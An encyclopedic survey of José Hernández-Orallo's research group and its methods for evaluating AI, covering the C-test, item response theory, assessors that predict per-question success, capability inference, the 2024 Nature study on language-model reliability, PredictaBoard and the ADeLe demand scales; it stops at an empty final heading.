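# José Hernández-Orallo's research group and its influence on how AI is evaluated

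## The Valencia and Cambridge groups and their first methods, 1998 to 2021

José Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist who studies how to measure intelligence, natural and artificial. Since the late 1990s he and a changing group of co-authors have worked on the practical problem of using an artificial intelligence (AI) system's results on one test to predict how it will perform on other tasks. Researchers usually evaluate AI systems by their average score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems that many systems attempt. That average depends on the choice of problems as well as on the system, and much of the group's work consists of methods for separating the two effects.

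The group is based in Valencia and Cambridge. The older base is the Universitat Politècnica de València, where Hernández-Orallo is a professor at the Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The other is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where, according to his web page, he is now Director of Research, on partial leave from Valencia. The two are connected through Kinds of Intelligence, a Cambridge programme that studies machines, humans and other animals together. The programme's page lists him under his Valencia post, alongside the psychologist Lucy Cheke and the philosopher Karina Vold. According to Cambridge Advance Online, the university's provider of online courses, he co-leads the programme's CAPAIBLE Lab and has a doctorate in logic and philosophy of science as well as his computer science degrees.

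Six collaborators recur in the group's publications. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, from Valencia, co-wrote most of the early statistical work and by 2021 held a post at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Wout Schellaert worked with Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed on *Training on the Test Set* (2022) and is first author of *Your Prompt is My Command* (2023). John Burden is first author of *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022). Ryan Burnell co-wrote *Not a Number* (2022), which is about which features of a test question to record when measuring capabilities. Lexin Zhou is first author of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* and of a 2024 article in *Nature* on the reliability of large language models. Lorenzo Pacchiardi works with Hernández-Orallo and Cheke in Cambridge on a benchmark of data-science tasks for AI agents.

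### The C-test

In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado published a sequence-completion test called the C-test (the C stood for comprehension). The test-taker sees the start of a series of letters and has to supply what comes next, as in many IQ tests. The C-test introduced a new way to rate a question's difficulty, based on the length of the shortest program that produces the series. Test designers normally rate difficulty by giving the question to people and counting how many get it wrong.

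The underlying quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x) = min{ℓ(p) : U(p) = x}, the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a general-purpose computer U print the series x. No procedure can compute K exactly for every series. A variant by the mathematician Leonid Levin also counts running time: Kt(x) = min{ℓ(p) + log₂ τ(p)}, where τ(p) is the number of steps that p takes. Kt measures how difficult it is to find p by search. A search that runs all programs with growing step budgets finds p after at most about 2^ℓ(p) × τ(p) steps. Kt is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so each additional bit doubles the work. If the minimum is reached by a 10-bit program that runs for 8 steps, Kt is 13 and the search takes up to about 8,192 steps.

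*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), which rebuilds the test around language models, describes how the original worked. The original test's programs were written in a deliberately tiny machine language, and its designers found the shortest ones by enumeration. They also required each series to be "unquestionable", meaning that no program of similar length could continue it differently. The series a, b, c, a passes because every short program that fits it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c fails because the rule "write the nth letter n times" continues it with c, while an about equally long rule, "one a, then each letter twice", continues it with d.

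The difficulty of a C-test question is therefore set before anyone attempts it and does not change when better systems arrive. The test covers little besides abstract induction, because the tiny machine has no prior knowledge and can express few kinds of pattern. The choice of machine is also somewhat arbitrary, since Kolmogorov complexity can differ between two machines by as much as the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's.

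### From tasks to capabilities

In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016; print version 2017), Hernández-Orallo reviewed how the field tests its systems and called for a move from task-oriented to ability-oriented measurement. Task-oriented measurement records performance, a system's score on a particular set of instances (the individual questions or problems in a test), which changes when the set changes. Ability-oriented measurement is concerned with capability, a property of the system itself. Researchers infer capabilities from results and use them to explain and predict success across tasks.

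Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that success at one task is a poor guide to what else a system can do. Chess is the standard example. Computers reached a superhuman level at it in the late 1990s, but Go, an apparently similar board game, took another 20 years and a completely different approach. Employers and schools already act on this when they assess people, mostly testing abilities and skills and only occasionally the exact task at hand. Doing the same with machines is difficult because capabilities can't be observed directly, and a test that measures a given ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Ability-oriented evaluation therefore needs a statistical model to infer capabilities from observed successes and failures.

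### Item response theory

The group took its model from educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) gives the probability that a test-taker succeeds on an instance. In the two-parameter version,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the instance's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When θ equals b, the probability of success is one half, so a system's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The parameter a, the instance's discrimination, sets how sharply the probability of success changes around that point.

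If a system has θ = 1 and every instance in a benchmark has a = 1, the system succeeds on easy instances (b = 0) with probability σ(1), or 73%, and on hard ones (b = 2) with probability σ(−1), or 27%. With equal numbers of both, its average score is 50%. If the designers change the mix so that 90% of the instances are hard, the average falls to 0.1 × 73% + 0.9 × 27%, or about 32%, even though θ is still 1. Raising a to 4 would widen the gap between easy and hard instances, and the same system would succeed on 98% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones.

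Analysts don't know θ, a or b beforehand, so they estimate all three from a table of results with one row per system and one column per instance. They first guess the abilities, for example from the number of correct answers, then fit the difficulties and discriminations to those guesses, refit the abilities, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, warn that these estimates may change when the set of systems or problems changes. Part of the reason is that the formula doesn't fix the zero of the scale, since adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts usually set the zero by assuming how ability is distributed among the systems in the table.

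A system's IRT ability therefore depends on which other systems took the test. That is tolerable for human exams, whose populations are large and fairly stable, but AI has no natural population, since anyone can add fifty variants of one model to the table of results. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a 2024 tutorial in which Hernández-Orallo took part, describes a second problem, which matters more for prediction: a new instance has no difficulty value until other systems have attempted it, so IRT cannot predict which systems will succeed on it. The C-test has neither weakness, but it works only for artificial sequences.

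### Classifiers as test-takers

In 2019, Martínez-Plumed, Ricardo Prudêncio, Adolfo Martínez-Usó and Hernández-Orallo published a journal article on IRT for machine learning, *Item response theory in AI: Analysing machine learning classifiers at the instance level*. A classifier is a program that assigns each example to a category, such as "heart disease" or "no heart disease". The article treats classifiers like people taking an exam and the examples in a dataset like the questions. It set out a full procedure for applying IRT to machine learning experiments, using 128 classifiers from 11 kinds of algorithm, and examined why parameter values differ between examples and what that means for the algorithms. According to *NASirt* (2020), the article treats a classifier's ability as the level of difficulty at which it can still solve the problems. *Data vs classifiers, who wins?* (2021), by other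 researchers, describes the article as the most complete work of its kind.

An earlier conference paper by the same four authors, *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning* (2016), shows what the parameters mean in practice. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues used 128 classifiers from 15 families, with seven artificial ones among them, including a perfect classifier, one that is always wrong, and three that guess at random. They fitted the three-parameter version of IRT, P(success) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), where the guessing parameter c is the success rate of a test-taker with no ability. For an exam question with four options, c would be 0.25.

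As expected, an instance's difficulty tracked the share of classifiers that got it wrong. In a toy dataset of 200 instances, the 20 with deliberate noise had negative discrimination, which means that weaker classifiers did better on them than stronger ones. The other 180 had positive discrimination. A negative value can therefore expose a wrong label, though in real data it may also mark a correctly labelled example that lies among examples of another category. The guessing parameter lost its meaning. Across four instances of the toy dataset, which had three categories, it ranged from almost 0 to 0.71, and the researchers concluded that it only gives the curve extra freedom to fit the data.

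The artificial classifiers also exposed a fault in the ability estimates. Many ordinary classifiers received higher estimates than the perfect one, because success on instances with negative discrimination lowers the IRT estimate. Removing those instances moved the perfect classifier to the top and the one that always errs to the bottom. IRT ability estimates are therefore trustworthy only after someone has screened the instances, and the screening may discard odd but valid ones.

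After the screening, the researchers could plot each classifier's accuracy against difficulty. On a set of 270 heart-disease records, a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the category of the most similar known cases, was the best of nine on instances of low and medium difficulty but second from last on the hardest. Its overall accuracy of 93% did not show this difference.

A single ability value can also conceal uneven performance. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo analysed results from Atari games and a general video-game competition, and added an indicator called generality, which measures how consistently a system succeeds on easy problems and fails only on difficult ones. A pocket calculator that fails on very long numbers is still a general multiplier, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not be, even if both had the same average score. The variance of their results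 cannot distinguish them, because for pass-or-fail results with average p it is always p(1 − p) and so gives no information beyond the average. A measure of generality therefore has to take the difficulty of the problems into account. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues extended the idea to natural as well as artificial intelligence in a 2021 paper on a generality metric.

### Fourteen capabilities, and the jobs that need them

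These models place a system on one scale, and a user often wants to know which capability is missing. In 2019 Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed a list of 14, which they called cognitive abilities:

- memory
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning and acting
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
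- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
- metacognition, the assessment of one's own reliability and limits

They merged lists from human psychology, research on animal cognition and the subfields of AI. Hernández-Orallo explains that human taxonomies alone were not enough, because they group abilities that occur together in people but may occur separately in a machine. They kept two entries separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. This rule relies on judgement about what is conceivable, and they did not derive the 14 entries from test results of AI systems.

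Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, used the list as a bridge between work and AI research. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo were among the authors. On one side stood 119 occupations, described by how intensively each involves 59 tasks, such as writing letters or lifting people. On the other stood 328 AI benchmarks. Six annotators marked which capabilities each task absolutely requires, discussed the results and marked them again, and a capability counted if at least two of the six had chosen it. AI specialists did the same for the benchmarks. The cut-off was coarse. For carrying heavy loads, all six annotators chose navigation and only two chose attention and search, and both entered the calculation as a plain yes. (The group's later ADeLe scales grade how much of a capability an instance demands.)

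An occupation's exposure score is Σ wⱼaⱼ, summed over the 14 capabilities, where wⱼ is the relative weight of capability j in the occupation and aⱼ is the relative amount of AI research activity on benchmarks that require it. The weights for each occupation add up to one. A surgeon and a person who screens offensive images both depend on vision, but the surgeon also depends on skilled movement, so research on vision alone raises the surgeon's score less.

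The study rated office clerks, doctors and teachers as more exposed to AI than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants, and exposure tended to rise with wages. Almost no research activity went into social interaction or metacognition. The authors derived aⱼ from how often documents in an online archive of AI news and papers mentioned each benchmark, with data up to 2018, so it measures research activity rather than what AI can do. They acknowledge that heavy activity need not bring progress. They also thought AI was more likely to assist exposed workers than to replace them. The study is useful for evaluation because its middle layer of 14 categories connects benchmark results to jobs that no benchmark imitates, provided that the categories are the right ones.

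### Judging a prediction

A useful capability estimate has to predict results on instances the system has not yet attempted. The group's later work uses two standard measures of how good such predictions are. Suppose a predictor puts a system's probabilities of success on four questions at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the system gets only the first and third right.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Here, the successes and failures form four pairs. The predictor ranks three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, giving 0.6 to the success and 0.7 to the failure. Its AUROC is therefore 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

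Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed success rates. The forecasts average 0.6 and the system succeeded half the time, so the forecasts were slightly too high. Four questions are far too few to judge calibration. A proper check would test, for example, whether the system succeeded on about 70% of all the questions with forecasts near 0.7.

A predictor can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all four forecasts preserves their order, so AUROC stays at 0.75, but the average forecast drops to 0.3 against a success rate of 0.5. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 matches the success rate exactly on these questions, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it ranks no question above another. Someone choosing which of a system's answers to double-check mainly needs the ranking, while deciding whether the system is reliable enough to use at all requires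 accurate probabilities.

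## Predicting success and failure on single questions, 2022 to early 2025

In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) proposed training a second model, which they called an assessor, to predict results on instances no system has attempted. IRT cannot make these predictions. The assessor, written R̂(r | π, μ), estimates the probability of result r when a system with profile π attempts instance μ. The profile might include the system's size or design. The title refers to using a test's results to train a different model, which is safe once the test is over, even though researchers keep test questions out of the tested system's training data.

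Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed giving every deployed AI system its own assessor, a classifier that estimates the system's chance of success on a new instance before the system runs. Each time evaluators test a system, they record a description of the system, a description of the instance and the score. They then train a standard classifier to predict the score from the two descriptions. If the assessor's estimate for a new instance falls below a chosen threshold, the operator can reject the instance or pass it to a person.

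Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built an assessor for data wrangling, which here means converting dates, phone numbers and similar entries into a single format. They trained and tested it on results from four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and 22 Google models. They described each text by 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contained digits. The assessor was a random forest, which combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. They put all results on the same question into either the training data or the test data, so that the assessor could not learn that a small model had failed on a question and use this to forecast a larger model's result on it.

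On the GPT-3 data, the assessor reached an AUROC of 0.916. GPT-3's own confidence in its answers did slightly better, at 0.929, but is available only after GPT-3 has run. The researchers then tried a cautious rule that rejected any instance with a forecast below 1%, which removed about 5,340 of 24,604 instances. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of these, or 46% of all its failures. It had answered the other 226 correctly, about 4% of the rejected instances, so the lowest forecasts were somewhat too low. The share of correct answers rose from 55% across all instances to 69% among those that remained. The rule missed about 6,000 failures, and a higher threshold would have caught more of them but also rejected more correct answers.

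The 54 features suit data wrangling and little else. *Beyond the high score* (2025) also describes a more general weakness of assessors, which is that the most effective algorithms for training them don't by themselves reveal how each feature affects the forecast. So an operator may learn that a system will probably fail, but not which capability it lacks.

### Publishing results instance by instance

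Assessors need the score on every instance, but researchers rarely published those scores. In their *Science* article *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. Their first example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

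Burnell and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Report performance separately for the features of a problem that affect it, and explain any averaging.
- Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, with instances that vary systematically and carry annotations.
- Release every recorded result for each system on each instance.
- Release the labels and annotated features of those instances.

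They acknowledged that annotation takes labour and expertise, and that dividing results into small groups can make chance differences look like findings. Researchers also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. They suggested that funders could require researchers to release results, and that each set of results could have an identifier for others to cite.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. Burnell noted in VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks* that OpenAI reported GPT-4 scoring in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but didn't report which questions it got wrong. Outsiders can rerun such tests only at considerable expense. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author, acknowledged in the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* that new publishing habits can't solve the whole problem while so much development happens in industry.

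Openness has another drawback, which the *Science* article doesn't discuss. Public test questions can end up in the training data of later models, whose scores may then reflect memorization. Discover Magazine's *How leaky datasets undermine AI math reasoning claims* raises this problem for GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Evaluators could publish scores and annotations and keep the questions private, but then outsiders couldn't check the annotations or add new ones. Hernández-Orallo has since co-written several papers on this kind of contamination.

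### Two ways to infer capabilities

With results for many tasks in hand, a researcher can look for the capabilities behind them. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. It treats model i's score on task j as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors:

scoreᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂fᵢ₂ + … + errorᵢⱼ.

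Here fᵢ₁ is model i's level on the first factor, and the loading λⱼ₁ is how strongly task j depends on that factor. The analyst sees only the scores and has to estimate both values from them. If models that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, the method gives both tasks high loadings on the same factor. The analyst then has to decide what the factor means.

The data covered 29 language models and 27 tasks from HELM, a large public benchmark. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in scores. The researchers named them comprehension (33%), language modelling (predicting the next piece of text, 31%) and reasoning (17%). Larger models scored higher on all three. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50), so a single overall score would have hidden a trade-off.

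Twenty-nine models is a small sample for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on one standard index of fit, where analysts usually want at least 0.9. A Bayesian version of the analysis, which copes better with small samples, produced much the same three factors. But Ilić and Gignac found two factors when they analysed tasks from a different leaderboard in 2024, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The number of capabilities that factor analysis finds depends on which tasks and models are included.

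In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), Burden, Voudouris and colleagues wanted a method that works for a single system. Their measurement layouts are models in which the researcher specifies beforehand how capabilities and task features combine to produce success. Bayesian inference then starts from a wide range of possible capability levels and gives most weight to those that make the observed results likely.

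Their first example came from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents search for rewards in a simulated 3D arena. The researchers took 68 agents and 69 simple tasks, and described each task by the reward's size, its distance and its position relative to the agent. The layout gave every agent a navigation ability, a visual ability, a bias towards left or right, and a noise level for unexplained variation. Without the bias, the noise and some details of scaling, it amounts to

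P(success) = σ(navigation − distance) × σ(vision − smallness),

where σ is the same function as in IRT. The two parts are multiplied because skilled movement is no help to an agent that can't see the reward.

An agent called Juohmaru succeeded on 54% of the tasks. The layout put its navigation at 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3 and its vision at 0.92 on a scale up to 1.9. For a reward with distance 1.5 and smallness 0.92, the simplified formula multiplies 73% for navigation by 50% for vision, giving about a 37% chance of success. For a very large reward at the same distance (smallness 0), the chance is 52%. Both near and far rewards varied in size, so the pattern of failures could separate poor vision from poor navigation. But the estimates were rough, with standard deviations of 1.08 for navigation and 0.44 for vision.

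Burden and colleagues tested the forecasts on held-out tasks using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the layout's forecasts scored better than forecasts based on the agent's average. Agents outside that range nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, so there was little variation to explain.

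A harder trial concerned object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. One team of co-authors invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and another team tried to infer those abilities from test results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly but missed the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with tricks such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups, because the layout had no feature for the type of task and could attribute failure only to causes its designers had thought of.

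Factor analysis needs no such theory, but it needs many models, and its results, like those of IRT, depend on which models are included. The group later developed fixed scales partly to address this. Layouts avoid this dependence, but they require expert knowledge of the task and a carefully varied test, and few existing benchmarks are varied carefully enough.

### Why predictability matters

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and their co-authors argued that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. They imagined six self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy the weather is. An operator can raise A's success rate far above 62.5% by keeping it off the roads where it fails. The operator cannot tell in advance which trips E or F will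 fail, because their failures follow no simple pattern.

The argument is that people need to know beforehand whether an AI system's output will be correct or safe. They don't need to predict the exact output, since they often want something original. If a delivery robot loses a parcel, an explanation afterwards is less useful than a warning would have been. The argument also links predictability to legal liability, which depends on whether harm was foreseeable, and to human control, since a supervisor has to know when to intervene.

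Taken literally, putting predictability before performance is too strong a rule, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. The authors recommend looking for the best trade-off between the two. Predictability also depends on the predictor, since better features might reveal a pattern in E's failures.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, applied similar reasoning to AI risk. Calling a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will behave acceptably, so a bad evaluation can lead people to use an unsafe system. It can also create false confidence in a safety technique, because developers rely on evaluations to check whether the technique worked. Burden considered HELM one of the better benchmarks, yet its only sentiment test used film reviews. A program with no grasp of sentiment could pass by identifying the film and looking up its average rating.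 Burden admitted that this example may seem contrived, but a high score wouldn't rule out that a system had used this shortcut.

Burden also criticised tests for "dangerous capabilities", such as writing malware. The same programming skill can be used to attack or defend a computer, and having a skill doesn't show that a system will misuse it. Burden would rather have evaluators identify the circumstances and incentives that lead to dangerous behaviour. That seems right for systems that have the skill, but a capability test is still informative when a system lacks it, because a system that can't write malware won't do so under any incentives.

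### Are larger language models more reliable?

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined whether people could anticipate language models' errors. They studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" and others were "shaped up" with instruction tuning, human feedback or similar methods. Nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models differed only in this shaping, which helped separate the effects of shaping from those of size.

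The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks, which covered adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, answering questions about cities, answering questions about science, and transforming text. They used 15 natural wordings of the instructions for each benchmark. They rated difficulty from 0 to 100 as the percentage of people expected to fail, and calibrated the ratings with a human study. The anagram "efe" was rated 18, and a 16-letter one was rated 97. The researchers sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and replies that didn't address the question.

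Larger and shaped-up models gave more correct answers, and success generally fell as difficulty rose, so human ideas of difficulty were a fair guide on average. But the models still got easy questions wrong. The one exception was GPT-4 on easy science questions, where it was almost perfect. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty level, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

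The early models often avoided questions, whereas the later ones much more often gave plausible wrong answers. In a second human study, participants judging whether models' answers were correct frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. The researchers found no range of easy questions where either the models made no errors or people reliably caught them. Shaped-up models were less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. For example, a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

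Whether the newer models are less reliable depends on the measure. Suppose an old model answers 30% of questions correctly, avoids 50% and gets 20% wrong, while its successor gets 60% right, avoids 5% and gets 35% wrong. Wrong answers have become more common overall, but the error rate among the answers given has fallen from 40% to 37%. The fall in avoidance also doesn't necessarily mean that newer models are less cautious, because raw models sometimes avoided a question only by continuing the text with something that wasn't an answer.

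The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figures describe an earlier generation. Two medical studies from 2026 tested later models, with mixed results. *Beyond accuracy* evaluates twelve models as tools for automating assessment, with three runs each. Most were highly accurate when they completed the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, accuracy was close to the maximum, and models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions. Errors that cluster on hard questions are easier to anticipate than the scattered errors found in 2024, but this was a narrow multiple-choice test. Neither study repeated the *Nature* design, so neither shows how often current models fail on easy questions in other fields.

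### PredictaBoard

Different attempts at prediction were still difficult to compare. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. Researchers can improve a pair's score with a better assessor, a more predictable model or both. The assessor may use the model's internal activity while the model reads the question, but not the model's answer.

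Scoring the assessor alone would give the top rank to a model that always fails, because its results are easy to forecast. PredictaBoard therefore measures the share of instances a pair can accept while keeping errors below a set limit. In the earlier example of four questions, the forecasts were 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the system got the first and third right. Accepting all four gives 50% correct answers, the top three 67%, and the top two 50%. Only accepting the top question alone keeps errors below 20%, so the pair scores 25% at that limit. An assessor that ranked both successes first would have raised the score to 50%.

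Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region and report it for error limits of 5%, 10% and 20%. The stricter limits are more informative, because a model that is right 85% of the time already meets the 20% limit across all instances and so gets the maximum score even with a useless assessor.

The benchmark includes question-by-question results for 41 model versions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and for 38 of them on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. Assessors are trained on one part of MMLU-Pro, then tested on other MMLU-Pro questions and on all of BIG-Bench Hard. The second test is out-of-distribution, meaning that it uses a benchmark held out during training. An assessor that has only learned which MMLU-Pro subjects a model does poorly in may do well on the first test and poorly on the second. To do well on both, it needs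 descriptions of questions that mean the same thing in both benchmarks. The assessors in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) use ratings of how much of each capability a question demands.

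## Measuring capabilities and tendencies on fixed scales, 2025 and 2026

The results of both IRT and factor analysis can change when new models are added to the comparison. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint by Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and a large team, introduced a method that avoids this. Each question in its test set, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has ratings on 18 scales, each of which measures how much the question demands of a particular capability or kind of knowledge. A model's ability scores depend on which of these questions it answers correctly, not on other models' results.

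*Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, and the paper's supplement explains why psychologists seldom work this way. A person might answer 50 questions, so one odd question can distort the estimate of their abilities, and other people's results help to correct it. A language model can answer more than 16,000, enough to estimate its abilities from its own results alone.

### Eighteen scales

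Eleven of the scales measure demands on capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and mind modelling (working out what others believe, want or feel). The researchers started with Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list of 14, kept the seven entries that suited language models and split some of them. Five more scales measure knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life.

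The other two, volume and atypicality, record features that make a question harder without requiring more of any capability. An exercise of ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, is harder than a single addition but needs no more skill with numbers, so the extra difficulty counts as volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. A separate rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess fails, for example 75 for a question with four options.

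Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example questions per level. The researchers wanted each level to mean the same thing on every scale. Roughly one person in ten should be able to answer a level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question and one in 10,000 a level-5 question. They derived this rule of thumb from education statistics and extended it to the other scales by judgement.

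One of their examples fits the rule badly. They suggest level 4 in mind modelling for the Sally-Anne task, where the test-taker has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. Under the rule, only about one person in 1,000 should be able to pass, but most schoolchildren can.

### GPT-4o as the rater

The researchers applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which required 289,944 ratings. People usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours to do all the ratings. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o instead. For each rating, the model received a rubric and a question, reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5.

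Five of the authors checked a sample of 900 ratings, with three independently rating each question. The group then discussed ratings that differed by two levels or more and settled smaller differences by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. Before the discussion, agreement among the human raters was slightly lower (0.83), partly because some questions were beyond their expertise. The check shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as members of the team do, but not that the ratings are right, and the authors accept that no ground truth exists.

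### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers select the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. For knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 of the 16,108 questions qualified. They calculate the model's success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as the demand rises. As in IRT, ability is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time.

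Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower its score to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability.

The estimate does not depend on other models, but it depends partly on the choice of questions. Most questions make several demands at once, and according to the *Nature* supplement, the demands that tend to accompany the one being measured affect its curve. The curve-fitting also assumes that success falls to zero at level 20. Few questions in the set reach level 5, so the ability scores above 5 that some models received depend heavily on this assumption.

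The 18 abilities form a profile, which a user can compare with the demands of a new question. In the preprint's example, a system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system should fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2, which its high ability on the third scale does not offset.

The researchers also tried to forecast success from this comparison, using a formula that applies the function σ from IRT to ability minus demand on each scale and takes the geometric mean. In the example, ignoring guesswork, the four values are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%, and their geometric mean is 52%. That is much too high, since the second scale alone gives 12%. Across the 15 models in the study, the formula ranked questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.74, but its forecasts differed from the observed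 success rates by about 21 percentage points on average.

### How well the ratings predict success

The researchers got better results with an assessor, training one random forest per model to predict success from the 18 demand ratings and unguessability. They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest given word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor. The ratings-based assessor took four seconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time needed to produce the ratings.

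The *Nature* supplement adds a much simpler alternative, in which GPT-4o rated each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. The table shows the average AUROC of all four, with more weight on the more accurate models. "Familiar tasks" means new questions from tasks that were in the assessor's training data.

| Questions | 18 scales and unguessability | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings | Single difficulty rating |
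|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 | 0.729 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.704 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 | 0.699 |

On familiar tasks the scales only matched the fine-tuned model's ranking, but their forecasts were better calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point against four. Their advantage in ranking appeared on new tasks and grew on new benchmarks. The *Nature* version has nearly identical averages for the scales: 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747. (Two table captions in the supplement swap the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks, but its other tables confirm the order.)

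The single difficulty rating is the more demanding comparison. The 18 scales beat it by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. For two of the four DeepSeek models, the single rating was slightly better on new benchmarks than the scales had been in the preprint (0.70 against 0.69, and 0.71 against 0.70). These are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the scales generally worked less well for such models. For OpenAI's o1, the scales' AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The authors blame a shortage of very hard questions and a narrow mix of benchmarks. They expect more varied data to close most of the gap but haven't yet shown that it does.

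*ADeLe*, Microsoft's article about the *Nature* version, says the method predicts success on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88. If so, it applies to familiar tasks and measures how well the assessor ranks questions, not how often its forecasts are right.

### What the profiles revealed

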